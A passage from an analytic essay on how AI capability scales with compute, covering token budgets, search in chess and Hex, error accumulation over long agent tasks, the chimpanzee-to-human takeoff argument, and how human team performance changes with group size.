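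AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a task requires grows with the time it takes a person, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If a benchmark has as many tasks that take a person between 6 minutes and an hour as tasks that take between one hour and ten, each tenfold increase in tokens will let the system complete a similar number of additional tasks, even though the tokens needed per hour of human work hardly change. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, supports this account. It found that a model's successes on any one task fall within a narrow range of token counts, so the smooth overall curve comes from adding up many tasks of different sizes.

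The gains from more computation therefore look larger when measured by task length than by success rate. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. This sevenfold increase from 20 times the compute means that task length grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.65. AISI reports that the 50-million-token runs cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. The trend in measured progress for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

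Redwood Research expects this near-linear stretch to end for any given model, after which extra tokens achieve less and less. Better models extend the stretch to longer tasks.

### Board games

Strength is easier to measure in board games because the rules define who has won. Players have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On the strength scale described earlier, a player twice as strong as its opponent wins two games out of three, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points. So if doubling the search adds 120 points, strength grows linearly with search.

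The chess program Stockfish gets both increasing and diminishing returns from extra search, depending on how much it already does. Blass, in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, reports that going from 100 to 200 positions per move added 40 Elo points, an exponent of about 0.3, while going from 3,125 to 6,250 added 286 points, an exponent of 2.4. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which covers more than 110,000 games, found that with much more search, each doubling added less and less until the curve almost flattened. Draws may be part of the reason, since two nearly perfect players will usually draw even if one searches much more than the other. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass guesses that extra speed would help more in a version of chess without draws.

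The best measurement of how training and search substitute for each other comes from Hex, a game in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through future moves. Until play became nearly perfect, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, which means the odds of winning grew as the ratio of the players' compute raised to the power 1.25. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. The same odds arise if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, so skill at Hex may resemble having a larger pool of strategies to choose from.

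Jones then varied how far the finished models searched before each move. Their ratings followed an S-curve as search increased, and ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at run time than in training, but search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

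### The trade in language models

Measurements for language models give a similar ratio, though they are much rougher. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models trained with about 10^25 and 10^24 operations. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the models trained with more compute used about 111,000 tokens, while those trained with less used 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The post's text, however, gives a ratio equivalent to 25.

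Even a factor of 14 may overstate the extra compute, because larger models use more operations per token. If model size follows the 2022 scaling law and grows with the square root of training compute, the smaller models would need only four to five times as many operations as the larger ones. The comparison also averages the top ten models in each group, which differ in age and method as well as training compute.

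OpenAI's two gpt-oss models make a fairer comparison, since they came out on the same day and one had nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model did. But on tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more.

These measurements cover about a tenfold difference in training compute. They don't show that a model with a thousandth of the training compute could catch up by using more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every half-year of releases, at a level that rose over time.

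The tradeoff between run-time compute and training compute is different for reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that 100 times the run-time compute improves a model as much as 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate is based on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

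A developer who expects to make many attempts per problem may also want to train a smaller model, because it can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, calculated the best way to divide compute between training and repeated attempts. The best plan was to train a much smaller model on far more text than the 2022 law recommends. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so their forecasts for larger ones are extrapolations.

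### What more run-time compute cannot replace

If a model has no chance of solving a problem in one attempt (*p* = 0), more attempts will not help. None of the eight Pythia models solved a single programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts, probably because they had seen little code in training. Further training can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' model solved about 57% to 59% of problems at least once before reinforcement learning on writing solutions and 73% after it, although earlier research on mathematics had found no such expansion.

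Lack of knowledge may be another limit. The plateau on HealthBench could mean that the models lacked medical facts that more reasoning would not supply, though McFadyen and colleagues note that the grading or the set-up could also explain it. On all six benchmarks where they compared generations, newer models solved problems that older ones had failed to solve even with very large token limits.

In chess, a better program can play strongly while examining far fewer positions. Deep Blue examined at least 200 million positions per move when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish needs fewer than 100,000 to beat a program about as strong as a top human player.

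## Can small gains in ability have large effects?

Extra compute often improves accuracy only slightly. A slight improvement can still have a large effect if a task has many steps that all have to go right, if a problem requires a minimum level of ability, or if success means beating a rival.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has *t* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability p^t, and the longest task it can complete half the time has this many steps:

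ln 0.5 / ln p

Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens that task from 69 steps to 693. When *p* is close to 1, the formula is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
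| 99% | 69 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The last two improvements in the table would each raise the score on a single-step benchmark by less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. A model that starts at one step and keeps doubling its task length needs per-step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so each doubling takes a smaller gain than the last.

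Smaller gains don't necessarily take less compute, though. If mistakes per step fell only as fast as reducible error does under the 2022 scaling law, doubling the task length would take about 90 times the compute, a returns exponent of only 0.15. Chaining steps removes the ceiling on the measure but doesn't by itself make returns superlinear. The trends in task length imply exponents of about 0.6 to 1.0 on effective compute, so something else must also have improved, perhaps models' ability to fix their own mistakes.

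### What happens when models carry out long tasks

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens without those assumptions. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

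All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though the researchers had at most four sizes from each family. Combining several outputs from one model did not produce the same gains as using a larger model.

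A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns. The models fell short because they became less accurate as they went along, partly in response to their own mistakes. When the researchers inserted more wrong answers into a model's history, its accuracy on the hundredth turn fell further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well after a long history of correct answers, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. This is likely because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors probably continues with more errors.

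Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every previous answer was wrong. It also let models do far more in a single turn. With a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, while leading models that answered without reasoning could add no more than six. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per step and Claude about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would explain a fivefold difference in length. But adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and Sinha and colleagues consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

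Even when a model reasons, its accuracy on each step can depend on the length of the whole task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, work through chains of 24 or 48 simple calculations, with the same first 24 in both. It got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to 96. Extrapolating from a model's step accuracy on short tasks can therefore overestimate how long a task it can handle.

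### Does an agent keep failing at the same rate?

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so researchers have used time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time explained METR's results well. By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted the success rate on tasks of length *t* with

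exp(−(t/s)^k)

where *s* sets the timescale. A *k* of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower *k* means a rate that falls as the task continues. The AI agents had values around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37.

This makes a large difference to anyone who needs reliable work. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate would mean it completes nine-minute tasks 99% of the time. With a *k* of 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds. Ord warns that the task length at 99% is very uncertain, because METR's own S-curve fits the data slightly better and gives a length about 20 times Hamilton's.

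Zhao shows that we cannot tell from either curve whether the risk of failure falls during a task. In an invented example, half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy, and its chance of failing in each hour is 50% on a hard task and 1% on an easy one. Its average success rate falls by about a quarter between one-minute and one-hour tasks, but by only about 1% between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks, because by then nearly all its successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant within every task.

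### Recovering from mistakes

An agent that repairs its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than one that makes mistakes at the same rate but doesn't fix them. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and the 69-step limit rises to 693. Fixing 99% would raise it to 6,931. A modest improvement in checking can therefore extend the tasks an agent can complete as much as a large reduction in the number of mistakes it makes.

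How well agents recover from mistakes depends on what they can see. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that showing small coding models their own failed program lowered performance by 6.1 percentage points, while showing them successful solutions to other problems did not lower it. At seven billion parameters, the harm from seeing a failed attempt had largely disappeared. For agents that act on files and databases, hiding a mistake can be worse than showing it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let another model take over. A note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value raised the share of remaining items that the second model got right from 51% to 66%. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the correct value lowered the share from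 50% to 44%, because the record now hid an error that still existed, or perhaps because it misled the model about what work remained.

Repeating a step does not fix some errors. *LEAD* (2026) points out that a model that is consistently wrong on one step will almost never finish the task, even if it takes a majority vote at each step and is excellent at all the others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly off course and rarely recovered. The survey treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, and the evidence supports little more than that. Fewer mistakes allow much longer tasks, but the size of the gain depends on how mistakes cluster and whether the agent notices them.

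### Thresholds

A small gain in ability can also take an agent from almost always failing at a particular problem to usually succeeding. An agent with 95% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes it 90% of the time. The success rate on a single task follows an S-curve as ability increases, as benchmark scores do. If partial work is worthless, as half a proof may be, the value of the agent's work follows the same curve.

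Across many tasks, the change is more gradual. METR's S-curve can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness. Zhao's fits put β close to 1 for several leading models. At exactly 1, going from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length requires a time horizon 81 times as long. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes about two years.

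Individual tasks probably have sharper thresholds than this average suggests. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated attempts at METR's tasks. In 83% of the sets of attempts, the model either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A slightly better model might therefore solve one task reliably and do no better on the next. The total effect depends on how many valuable problems lie just beyond what current models can do, and we can't infer that number from a curve for a different set of tasks.

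### Contests

In a contest, the difference between the competitors matters more than how good either is, and a small advantage can be nearly decisive if it lasts through many rounds. In a game without draws, a player rated 100 Elo points above their opponent wins 64% of single games but more than 99% of matches played to 51 wins.

In Hex, a player with ten times its opponent's training compute would win about 95% of games, but if both players use ten times as much, neither gains an advantage. Contests like this support the claim that a small lead in ability can bring one company or country a large reward, but they don't show that everyone's output grows faster. The Hex ratings also come from games with equal starting positions, whereas in business or war, money, information and luck can outweigh a lead in ability.

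### From chimpanzees to humans

The most famous argument that modest gains in ability can have enormous effects compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky's version of the argument is stronger than the usual summary, that four times the hardware brought a vast increase in intelligence. He thinks brain size alone "tells us very little", since most of the difference is almost certainly in how the brain works. If enlarging an ape's brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, because organ size can change quickly.

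Evolution had no foresight and relied on random mutation, and its basic method hardly changed as mammals evolved. Steady selection still produced large gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky infers that intelligence rose at least in proportion to the total selection pressure. If so, a system that could deliberately redesign itself, and became better at redesign as it improved, should progress faster and faster.

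Energy use gives some support to this view. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain could have shrunk and saved energy, but our ancestors' brains grew. Better brain design must therefore have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. This is evidence against sharply diminishing returns as human brains evolved, but it doesn't give a returns exponent for brain size or show that the trend continued. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so there has probably been no strong recent pressure for larger ones.

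Comparisons across other species also suggest that noticeable differences in intelligence require many more neurons, although primates get more from each neuron than most other animals do. These comparisons are rough because no single test measures intelligence fairly across species, but the conversion from AI benchmarks also suggests slow returns to size. At 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, a fourfold increase would add only about 30 points, far less than the gap between a chimpanzee and a human engineer.

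*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes another reply, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at these things. AI developers, by contrast, already try to improve the abilities that make their systems useful, so they should have left fewer easy gains. This reply weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it, because developers could still be overlooking an important ability.

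### The role of culture

Much of what separates humans from chimpanzees may be knowledge that no individual could have discovered alone. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how brains and culture could have evolved together. The model assumes that larger brains are a greater burden on an animal but store more knowledge, which helps it survive and reproduce. The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals. Individuals could learn by trial and error or from a parent, and later generations could evolve a longer childhood in which to learn from the most knowledgeable adults.

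In one simulation, accumulated knowledge favoured brains that were better at learning from others, and those brains allowed more knowledge to accumulate. This feedback loop arose only under a narrow range of conditions. It required accurate copying, an environment where knowledge was useful, and enough trial and error to discover something worth copying. It also helped if the most successful individuals didn't have far more offspring than everyone else, since such a large difference would have favoured individual discovery too strongly. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) reports a similar loop in a separate simulation. These models show that such a process is plausible, but they don't show that it explains human history.

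Evolution seems to have crossed a threshold after which progress took off, but this may be weaker evidence for sudden jumps in AI than it first appears, because the need for culture in the model comes partly from the resources that large brains require. Suppose those resources grow with the square of the number of discoveries a brain must make for itself. One brain that makes 100 discoveries then needs 10,000 units, while 100 brains that make one discovery each need only 100 in total, plus something for learning from one another. If the resources grow only in proportion to the number of discoveries, a single brain can make all 100 with 100 units and has no need to share the work.

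AI seems closer to the second case, because running a model twice as large costs roughly twice as much and models don't age or die. On this reading, humans took off by finding a way around biological limits that AI doesn't face, so their take-off is only weak evidence that AI will make a sudden jump. Training costs rise faster than running costs, since training compute grows with the square of model size under the 2022 scaling law, but a developer pays for training only once and can then make many copies. Language models also start with a large part of human culture, because they learn from what people have written, so they can't gain a second time from simply acquiring it.

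Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that culture was a one-time gain and replied that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for culture. Speech and writing transfer knowledge slowly, whereas copies of an AI might pass complete skills to one another. The printing press came long after speech and writing, yet seems to have brought greater gains than either. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between their brains, they would probably never understand linear algebra, so communication can't fully explain humans' advantage over them.

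These are good reasons to doubt that we have passed every important threshold, but they don't show where the next one is. The evidence supports the premise that better brain design brought large gains without a huge increase in brain size. It remains unsettled how much of human achievement comes from individual intelligence, and we can't measure the returns to intelligence above the human level from the history of a single species.

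### Why do similar brains perform so differently?

Comparing people with each other avoids some of these problems, because they all belong to the same species and most have access to language and culture. People's brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, and brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in IQ. Yet one person may discover new mathematics while another struggles with algebra. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average person, though his brain was apparently less than twice the average size.

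Scaling laws seem to predict much smaller differences. If a brain 25% larger than average were like a model trained with 25% more compute, the 2022 law would predict only about 3% less reducible error. Several things could explain the discrepancy.

A small reduction in error might make many more tasks possible, because some tasks require a chain of correct steps or a minimum level of accuracy. If the number of solvable tasks rose quickly enough as error fell, it could even grow in proportion to brain size. But this can't explain why people with brains of the same size differ so much in ability.

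We may also exaggerate the differences in ability between people, because intelligence tests concentrate on the narrow range of tasks where people differ. They leave out tasks that almost everyone can do, such as recognising a chair, and tasks that nobody can do. This probably explains part of why small differences in ability seem to have large effects, but the ability to make a scientific discovery has large practical effects however we design the test.

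Brains may differ in quality more than in size. Many small harmful mutations could make signals in the brain noisier. This noise would do little damage to a quick judgement such as recognising a face, but its effects would accumulate over a long argument. This would fit the finding that people with higher IQs tend to react slightly faster. It would also mean that a brain of about the same size without such mutations could be considerably more intelligent than any we have seen.

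Some brains might have a better architecture and so learn more from the same number of neurons and the same experience. Large differences in architecture should be visible in brain scans, and they would be hard to reconcile with the smooth, bell-shaped distribution of IQ, which suggests many small genetic effects. Subtler properties, such as how quickly connections between neurons change, could vary smoothly and still matter a lot. People also differ in experience. For example, a child who enjoys mathematics may spend thousands of hours thinking about it.

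Quality and experience seem the most promising explanations for the variation among people, although nobody has established how much each contributes. Either would be consistent with the scaling laws, which describe models trained by similar methods with different amounts of compute. People differ in many ways besides brain size, so the variation among them is poor evidence that more hardware brings large returns. It is better evidence that two systems with nearly the same hardware can differ greatly in what they achieve.

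## How does the performance of human teams change with their size?

A larger team can do better than a smaller one, worse, or about the same, depending on how the task combines its members' work. The psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted tasks on this basis in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). In an additive task, such as shovelling snow, the members' efforts add up. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a riddle, only one member has to find the answer, so the result depends on the best member. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain on one rope, the result depends on the weakest member.

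Each kind of task has its own law of group size, even if nobody wastes any effort. Suppose that ability varies between people as IQ does, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that we assemble groups at random:

| Group size | Additive task: total work | Disjunctive task: expected best member | Conjunctive task: expected weakest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
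| 10 | 10 | 123 | 77 |
| 100 | 100 | 138 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 149 | 51 |

When members' work adds up, a group's output grows in proportion to its size. When the result depends on the best contribution, performance grows much more slowly than the group does, and when it depends on the worst, a larger group does worse. Most organisations do all three kinds of work. For example, programmers can write separate parts of a program side by side, but one good idea may settle its design, and one faulty part can delay its release.

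A group also has to recognise its best member's answer, much as an AI that makes many attempts needs a way to pick out the correct one. If it can, it may even do better than that member. In 1989, Larry Michaelsen and colleagues had students take course tests alone and then retake them in groups, and 215 of 222 groups scored higher than their best member. Groups can do this because a test has many questions and different members know different answers. Seeing the questions for the second time may also have raised the groups' scores.

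Steiner called the result a group could achieve its potential productivity, and put any shortfall down to lost coordination or lost motivation.

### Pulling ropes and shouting

The oldest measurements of such a shortfall come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, traced the original article and found that Ringelmann collected the data in the 1880s, mainly to compare ways of pushing and pulling a load, with group size as a side question. In the version of the results psychologists usually cite, one person pulled a rope with an average force of 63 kg, three people with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg. Eight people pulled only about four times as hard as one.

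Steiner noticed that the loss was proportional to the number of pairs in the group. Measured in units of one person's pull, two people (one pair) lost 0.14, three people (three pairs) lost 0.45, and eight people (28 pairs) lost 4.1. This looks like a coordination problem, because any two people may pull at different moments or in different directions. But the rule can't hold for larger groups, because it implies that total pull peaks at about seven people and that a group of 15 can't pull at all.

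*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) repeated the experiment with better equipment and 17 groups of six students. Pairs pulled at 91% of their members' individual strength and groups of three at 82%, but groups of six still pulled at 78%. To test how much of this loss came from poor coordination, the researchers blindfolded 36 students, one at a time, and placed each at the front of the rope. Up to five assistants stood behind, swaying the rope and grunting but not pulling. Students who believed they had five partners pulled at 86% of their individual strength. They had nobody to coordinate with, so they must have been trying less hard.

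Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, used a similar deception to study shouting. Students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a crowd, so they could not tell whether anyone else was shouting. The table compares the two experiments for groups of six.

| Task | Output per person in a real group, compared with alone | Output of a person who only believed five others were taking part |
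|---|---|---|
| Pulling a rope | 78% | 86% |
| Shouting | 36% | 74% |

Latane and colleagues concluded that about half the loss in shouting came from reduced effort, which they called social loafing, and half from poor coordination. In groups of six, coordination seems to have mattered somewhat more. Reduced effort alone would have left 74% of the sound, but the groups produced only half that much. Part of this further loss was physical, since sound waves can cancel out and people shout in slightly different directions.

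Effort per person fell roughly as group size to the power −0.14. If nothing else reduced output, total output would grow as group size to the power 0.86. That estimate is based on only three group sizes, with strangers doing short, dull tasks.

Large groups can also avoid loafing. The review *Making better decisions in groups* reports that people loaf more when they think that nobody can identify their contribution, that the group can do without it or that others will loaf too. In a 1981 follow-up by Williams, Harkins and Latane, students who believed the experimenters could measure each person's noise shouted about as hard in groups as alone. Coordination problems are harder to fix because coordinating takes more work as the team grows.

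### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and drew a famous lesson from it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of the people who already know the project, and someone has to divide the work again. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of *n* people has

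n(n − 1)/2

possible communication links, the same count of pairs that Steiner used. Ten people have 45 links and 100 people have 4,950, so a team ten times as large has 110 times as many.

Suppose that each link takes up 1% of the working time of both people it connects. In a team of 50, everyone spends 49% of their time communicating, and the team does as much work as about 25 people who never need to talk. Output peaks at about this size and then falls as the team grows, reaching zero at 101 people, when communication takes up everyone's time.

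Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the ten team leaders talk across teams, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495. At the same loss of output per link, those 100 people would do the work of 90. But this structure works only if members of different teams rarely need each other's knowledge. Otherwise, messages have to pass through the leaders, who may become a bottleneck. Brooks's law is therefore strongest for work that people can't easily divide, and for projects that will end before the newcomers have made up for the time spent training them.

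### Do open-source teams break the rule?

Researchers can test this with open-source software projects, which publish a record of who changed the code and when. Two groups, both with members at ETH Zurich, used such records and reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. It divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of active developers with the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes. Commits grew superlinearly, as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the number of developers multiplied output by about 2.5.

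Ingo Scholtes and colleagues then studied 58 larger projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. They counted anyone who had committed code in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured output by the number of characters changed per week. According to the summary in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), output per team member was proportional to team size to the power −0.86. Total output therefore grew only as team size to the power 0.14, so doubling the team added about 10%.

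Maillart and Sornette argued that the two results might not conflict, because the superlinear effect was weaker in larger projects and disappeared beyond about 30 to 50 active developers. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying both methods to both sets of projects. It also corrected a probable bias in each method. The table shows how many projects came out as superlinear.

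| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The answer depended much more on the method than on the projects. Sornette's method kept only the periods in which the relation between developers and output was statistically significant, which tended to discard slopes near zero and so raised the average. Scholtes's method included each project's first days, when one or two developers often upload a lot of code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look extremely productive. Correcting both biases and applying both methods to all the projects halved the gap between the two results.

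Much of the remaining gap may come from how each method defines a team, although Gut and Goldman did not test this. A project might have 100 contributors over a year, with 10 of them making one commit each in a quiet week and 30 making two each in the week before a release. The number of active developers triples and output rises sixfold, which implies an exponent of 1.6. But the project gains no members, and the extra developers may not make anyone more productive. The deadline leads more people to contribute and each of them to do more. The 295-day method can instead overstate team size, because someone who fixes one small bug counts as a full member for most of a year. Scholtes and colleagues still found diminishing returns after excluding people who had committed only once, but other occasional contributors remained.

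Sornette's group offered another explanation, which resembles a disjunctive task. A few exceptional developers make most of the commits, and a larger team is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers who make more than *r* commits falls as r^(−μ), and μ is below 1, the team's typical total grows as its size to the power 1/μ. Output then grows faster than team size even if nobody helps anyone else. But for the Apache web server, the measured μ of 0.92 gives an exponent of only 1.09, while the actual exponent was about 1.5, so exceptional developers seem to explain only a small part of the faster growth. Sornette's group also suggested that commits trigger further commits, for example when one developer fixes a bug in another's new feature. This would be an effect of working together, but a commit that repairs another commit isn't necessarily extra progress.

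The best estimate for larger teams probably comes from *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), which Scholtes co-wrote. The study covered 201 projects chosen to span the whole range of team sizes, excluded unusually large commits and compared eight measures of output. Doubling the team reduced output per developer by 22% to 30%, which implies a returns exponent between 0.49 and 0.64. These figures hold the pattern of collaboration constant, but that pattern usually changes as a team grows. Team size explained less than 15% of the variation in output per developer, which differed between small teams by a factor of up to about 10,000. The study also found weak evidence that output per developer rises at first as very small teams grow.

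In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three influential studies of software teams with four data-extraction tools, and in one of the three the choice of tool changed the conclusion. All these studies measure how much code changed, not how useful the changes were. Small open-source teams may have roughly linear or even superlinear returns, but the evidence for large ones points to sublinear returns.

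### When a group votes

A group making a judgement doesn't need to divide any work, because each member can give an opinion. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the better of two options, and that their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% if *p* is above 50%, and falls towards zero if *p* is below 50%. With a *p* of 60%, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 voters and 98% of the time in a group of 101.

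Real people's errors are rarely independent, because they read the same news, had similar teachers and listen to one another. A correction from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If every pair of voters has a correlation of ρ between their errors, a group of *N* people supplies as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent people. We can call this its effective team size. Bertalanič and Fortuna, who apply the same formula to AI agents, derive it by comparing how much the group's average vote varies by chance. For independent voters, this variance is p(1 − p)/N. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, because each person's errors now partly repeat those of the other N − 1.

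| People | Effective size at ρ = 0.01 | At ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 23 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If the correlation ρ between people's errors is 0.1, 30 people count as about 8 independent people, and no group can count as more than 1/ρ, or 10. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of even an enormous group would be right only about 74% of the time. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would raise the ceiling to 20, so a large group gains much more from members who make different mistakes than from additional members who make the same ones.

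Forecasting is a practical test of group performance because predictions can be checked against outcomes. In *More is Probably More* (2023), Nikos Bosse analysed predictions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The crowd's error, measured as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell by a roughly similar percentage with each doubling of the number of forecasters. Going from 100 to 200 forecasters reduced the error by almost the same percentage as going from 10 to 20.

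Returns declined more slowly than we would expect from a fixed correlation of 0.1. With that correlation, the part of the error that averaging can reduce would fall by 24% with the first doubling and by only 4% with the second. The forecasters' errors may have been less correlated, or later forecasters may have learned from earlier ones. Bosse also warned that other differences between questions could exaggerate the benefit of adding forecasters. For instance, a question that attracts more forecasters may also have more public information about it.

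Discussion can make errors more correlated, but it can also make each person more accurate. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that in the first year of a large forecasting tournament, people who worked in teams were on average 23% more accurate than people who worked alone. Whether a group should talk before it votes therefore depends on whether discussion would inform its members more than it would mislead them.

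### Are some groups generally smarter?

Groups that share knowledge better than others might do better at almost everything. Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for such a general ability in a 2010 paper in *Science*, using 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation in their scores. Individual intelligence tests show a similar pattern, so the researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or *c*. It also predicted how well the groups then played draughts against a computer.

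Surprisingly, *c* was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of the members. It was higher in groups whose members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups with more women. Groups with more women seemed to do better largely because women scored higher on the emotion test.

Later studies disagree about whether groups have a general factor of intelligence and what predicts it. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people in 2017 and found that members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women had no clear effect. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356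 groups from 22 studies, which again found a general factor. How well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

The larger analysis makes it more likely that some general factor exists, but several of the original researchers took part in it, and nobody has settled how much of the factor is just the intelligence of the members. The studies were also of small groups that met for a few hours. They suggest that two teams of the same size can perform very differently, but they don't show whether good conversation would still help an organisation of 10,000 people, where most members never speak to each other.

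### Kasparov against the World

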